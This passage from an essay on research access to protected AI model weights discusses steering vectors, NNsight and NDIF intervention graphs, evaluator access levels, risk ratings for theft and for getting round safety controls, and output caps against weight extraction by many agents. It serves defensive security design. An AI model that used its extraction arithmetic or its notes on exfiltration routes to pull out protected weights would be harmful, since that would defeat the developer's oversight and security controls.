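For steering, the researcher could send one set of honest answers and one of dishonest answers. The server would compute the steering vector from them and store it under a name, and the sampling call would accept that name and a strength. To compare two vectors, the researcher could request their cosine similarity, which the server would return to one decimal place.

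If the interface returned statistics about the weights, researchers could do some studies that seem to require the weight matrices themselves. Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruder dimensions, the strong new directions that adapter training adds to a matrix. The server could run their comparison and return one count per matrix, which would be 560 numbers for a model with seven matrices in each of 80 layers. To learn how those directions affect the model, a researcher would also need a call that weakens them and stores the result as a new model.

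Gradients are harder to summarise because researchers often want to do something new with each number. The gradient for *B* and *A* is a partial exception. With it and an upload call, a researcher could run any optimizer locally and upload the updated adapter after each step. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama-style model, a rank-32 adapter has about 420 million numbers, so each step would transfer about 0.8 GB in each direction. That is tolerable for a short test of a new optimizer, but if the optimizer first looked promising on an open model, a company would get the same result with less exposure by adding it to the optimizers it offers.

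### NNsight and NDIF

A menu requires the company to anticipate each experiment. Alternatively, the researcher can write the experiment as small operations on activations, which the server then runs. Researchers led from Northeastern University have built this for open models. Researchers write experiments in a Python library called NNsight, and a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs them.

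Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The script sets three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10 at the last token, which flips the meaning of the model's answer, so that it produces "lie", for example, instead of "truth". With remote execution, this works as follows:

1. The researcher's machine loads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its layers but no weights.
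2. NNsight turns the script into an intervention graph, a list of operations that records which values to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results.
3. The researcher's machine sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. The server runs the graph's operations in between the model's own.
5. The server returns the values that the script marked for saving.

The graph can't contain cycles. For example, a script can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same pass, because layer 10 has already run. The paper's version supported 217 basic operations from PyTorch, the library most researchers use. These are enough for patching, steering, gradients and training loops.

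A researcher can use values from one pass through the model in another without receiving them. An example in NNsight's documentation takes the activations at one layer from the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and inserts them while the model processes the same prompt about Shaquille O'Neal. The activations stay on the server, and the researcher gets back the predicted sport with and without the change.

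Keeping activations on the server also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends activations to the user's machine for editing and back again. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it computed the measurements on the server. The connection in their test carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the 13.1 GB of activations in the probe example would take more than three and a half minutes to arrive.

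#### What NDIF offers now

NDIF is available for free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Anyone can run NNsight on their own machines.

NDIF's *Get Started* lists models including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The service's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and offers to load other models, including checkpoints, on demand. The largest model it lists is Llama-3.1-405B. These models are older than the best open models of 2026, but they are large enough to show that the design works on models far larger than toy models.

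Such a service may also make new research possible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, even though much better open models existed. They suggest this is partly because large models are hard to run. If so, some of a company's own researchers might move up from small models if it built a shared server for its protected model.

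#### What a company would have to change

NDIF serves models whose weights anyone can download, so it has little reason to hide them. Its users work with a copy of the parameters, so they can read the weights but can't damage the model for everyone else. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists parameters, activations and gradients among the things users can access. A company that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to block access to the parameters and limit access to activations and gradients.

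It would also need to control every route by which results leave. In NNsight, for example, print statements in a remote script come back to the user as log messages, so a limit on saved values alone would miss them.

NDIF has broadened the range of permitted operations since the paper. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that NNsight 0.5 could run any code inside an experiment. NDIF's current documentation includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs, so some restrictions remain, but this is a weaker guarantee than a fixed list of mathematical operations. The change makes sense for a service meant to be easy to use, but the older design is the better starting point for a protected model.

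The older design also had an advantage over Garçon, Anthropic's tool for studying the internals of its own models. Garçon ran whatever code a researcher supplied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that this made it unsafe for several people to share one model, so each user needed a separate copy. For 100 researchers using a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights would take up 14 TB of memory instead of 140 GB, and an attacker could steal them from any of the 100 copies.

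Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for AI companies to offer this kind of access while keeping their parameters secret. Their tests show that the design is practical and fast, but they used only open models, so they did not test how well it would resist attempts to steal the weights.

### What outside evaluators ask for

Proposals for giving outside evaluators more access are useful evidence about demand, because anyone writing one has to say which kinds of access matter. Charnock and colleagues list 14 kinds for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, drawn from evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts.

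An adapter-based interface already covers seven of the 14 if the company lists the right models and lets evaluators switch off its safety filters:

- sampling before release
- sampling from earlier checkpoints
- sampling from a version without training to refuse harmful requests
- reading the model's full written reasoning
- switching the filters on and off
- fine-tuning on custom data
- reading log-probabilities

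The interface partly covers three more of the things these evaluators want: raw scores for possible next tokens, the choice of sampling algorithm, and custom losses. Two others concern the filters, which are separate from the model. The remaining two are a limited view of activations and full access to activations and gradients. Most of what the evaluators want therefore requires no new computation on the weights, and nearly all of what the interface lacks concerns activations and gradients.

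Even the highest access level in Charnock and colleagues' paper doesn't include downloading the weights. They suggest providing the deeper kinds of access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or through visits to the company's site.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes reading the weights in its highest level of access. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It rates how much each type of access contributes to various risks.

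| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High |

The report rates changing a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, in large part because somebody could tamper with a model that other people will use. This rating should count less against steering, noise and pruning on an adapter-based interface, where each researcher's changes apply to a separate adapter or altered copy and leave the original unchanged. A company whose main worry is theft should be more careful about calls that read internals. The ratings are indicative judgements, and they group reading activations with reading the weights, so they can't settle how risky it is to return a probe's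 accuracy.

Many of the security measures that Hurel and colleagues recommend would suit employees as well as outsiders. They include calls limited to one defined task, environments from which nobody can export files, reviews of query patterns, and passwords that expire automatically.

Companies may end up building one system for both employees and outside researchers. A commenter on the 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* argues that AI companies will want to depend less on trusting their employees, and that the technical work this requires will also make access for outsiders cheaper. The commenter also says that people who study AI models need fine-tuning, access to internals, and the ability to start a model's answer and have the model continue it. Tinker's sampling call already allows the last of these, because the researcher supplies the prompt as tokens and can include a partial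 answer.

This evidence is a limited guide to what a company's own researchers need. Evaluators mostly test finished or nearly finished models, so they rarely ask for new optimizers or pruning experiments. Their requests are most informative about the value of activation calls for safety work.

### Objections

The strongest reason to doubt the value of a menu of company-reviewed methods is that interpretability methods change quickly, as VPD did during a single project. By the time a company had reviewed and added one version, researchers might have moved to another.

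Smaller building blocks reduce this problem. Reading activations, replacing them, adding a vector and measuring the output are enough for many experiments, including some that the server's maintainers did not anticipate. Researchers can also run part of their code on their own machines, as they do with custom losses on Tinker and Fireworks. For example, a researcher's script could use one probe's accuracy to decide which layer to probe next. Methods that need unfamiliar computations on the model's internals remain difficult to support, but their developers can usually work on open models until the method is stable.

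However, the more freedom the server gives researchers, the closer it comes to giving them direct access to the weights. A server that accepts arbitrary Python loses most of its protection. An intervention graph is safer because it contains only operations that the maintainers have approved, none of which needs to open a file or a network connection. But it still gives an attacker more opportunities than a handful of fixed calls would, because a flaw in any one of the 217 approved operations might be enough.

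A cap on output helps even when the maintainers have missed something. Suppose each request can return at most 1 kB and each account can make 1,000 requests a day. One account could then extract 1 MB a day, so extracting 140 GB would take about 380 years. But 5,000 AI agents with separate accounts could do it in 28 days. The company needs a cap for the whole organisation as well as for each account, and should watch for many agents asking related questions.

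If a security team had to approve every experiment, the interface would be close to useless for interpretability, where researchers often choose the next measurement within minutes of seeing the last one. NDIF, for comparison, accepts jobs that last only a fraction of a second. The company should review each new operation once and then let researchers use it freely within their caps.

Reviewing a new operation will still take time, and some users don't have much. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who requested a new operation on the first day would probably not get to use it, so the company has to build common operations in advance. For urgent investigations, it also has to keep a few people with direct access who can run unusual measurements for others.

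#### Trying additions on open models first

A company can test which additions are worth building. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) describe a version of the Tinker calls in SkyRL, an open-source training system. Any training script written for Tinker can run unchanged on a team's own GPUs through this version. A company could add a new call there, connect it to an open model, and let its researchers use it for a few weeks. It could then check the records to see which calls people used and where they gave up and loaded the weights directly.

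An open model is also the right place to test security. The company could give a team access only to the new call and ask it to learn as much as possible about the weights. The company could then measure exactly how much the team had learned by comparing its findings with the real weights, and a successful attack would expose only weights that are already public.

The trial wouldn't test the protected server. Griggs and colleagues point out that the calls hide details such as how the system divides a model among machines, and the company would have to work those out again for its own model. A call that is easy to add to SkyRL could be much harder to add to a server that spreads a trillion parameters over hundreds of GPUs.

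### Which additions to make first

Calls that return nothing new add so little exposure that a company should rank them by usefulness and engineering effort. For calls that return internals, exposure matters more. A sensible order would be:

1. List more models. Earlier checkpoints, quantized versions and models without refusal training require no new type of call, and they admit studies of how behaviour develops as well as much of what outside evaluators request. Each one is another complete model to protect, but no more of it reaches the researcher.
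2. Add noise, quantization by recipe and the combining of stored adapters. All three are cheap, and they let safety researchers work on the protected model where a stand-in could mislead them.
3. Add probes, patching, ablation and steering, with summaries as the only output. These probably admit more safety research than any other step, because many common interpretability methods start from these few operations.
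4. Add listed activation losses and let researchers use a probe's score as a reward. The server will already be able to read activations by this point, so much of the work is done.
5. Add more optimizers and pruning by recipe. The exposure is tiny, but most of this research can use small or open models, so the company gains less from it. A company that is choosing an optimizer to fine-tune its protected model should move the menu up to second place.
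6. Add weight statistics, feature labels and influence scores as teams ask for them. Labels and influence scores take a lot of work for each new model, and simple weight statistics could come earlier if someone needs them.
7. Offer intervention graphs with a fixed list of operations and a strict cap on output. They admit experiments that no menu covers, but the company should first have run the simpler calls long enough to know what normal use looks like.
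8. Allow adapter uploads and small amounts of raw activations only for named people with a specific reason.

The interface should not expose bulk activations, gradients for the base weights, or the weights themselves. Researchers who need them should work on a secured machine, where the company can monitor their work and nothing leaves without a check.
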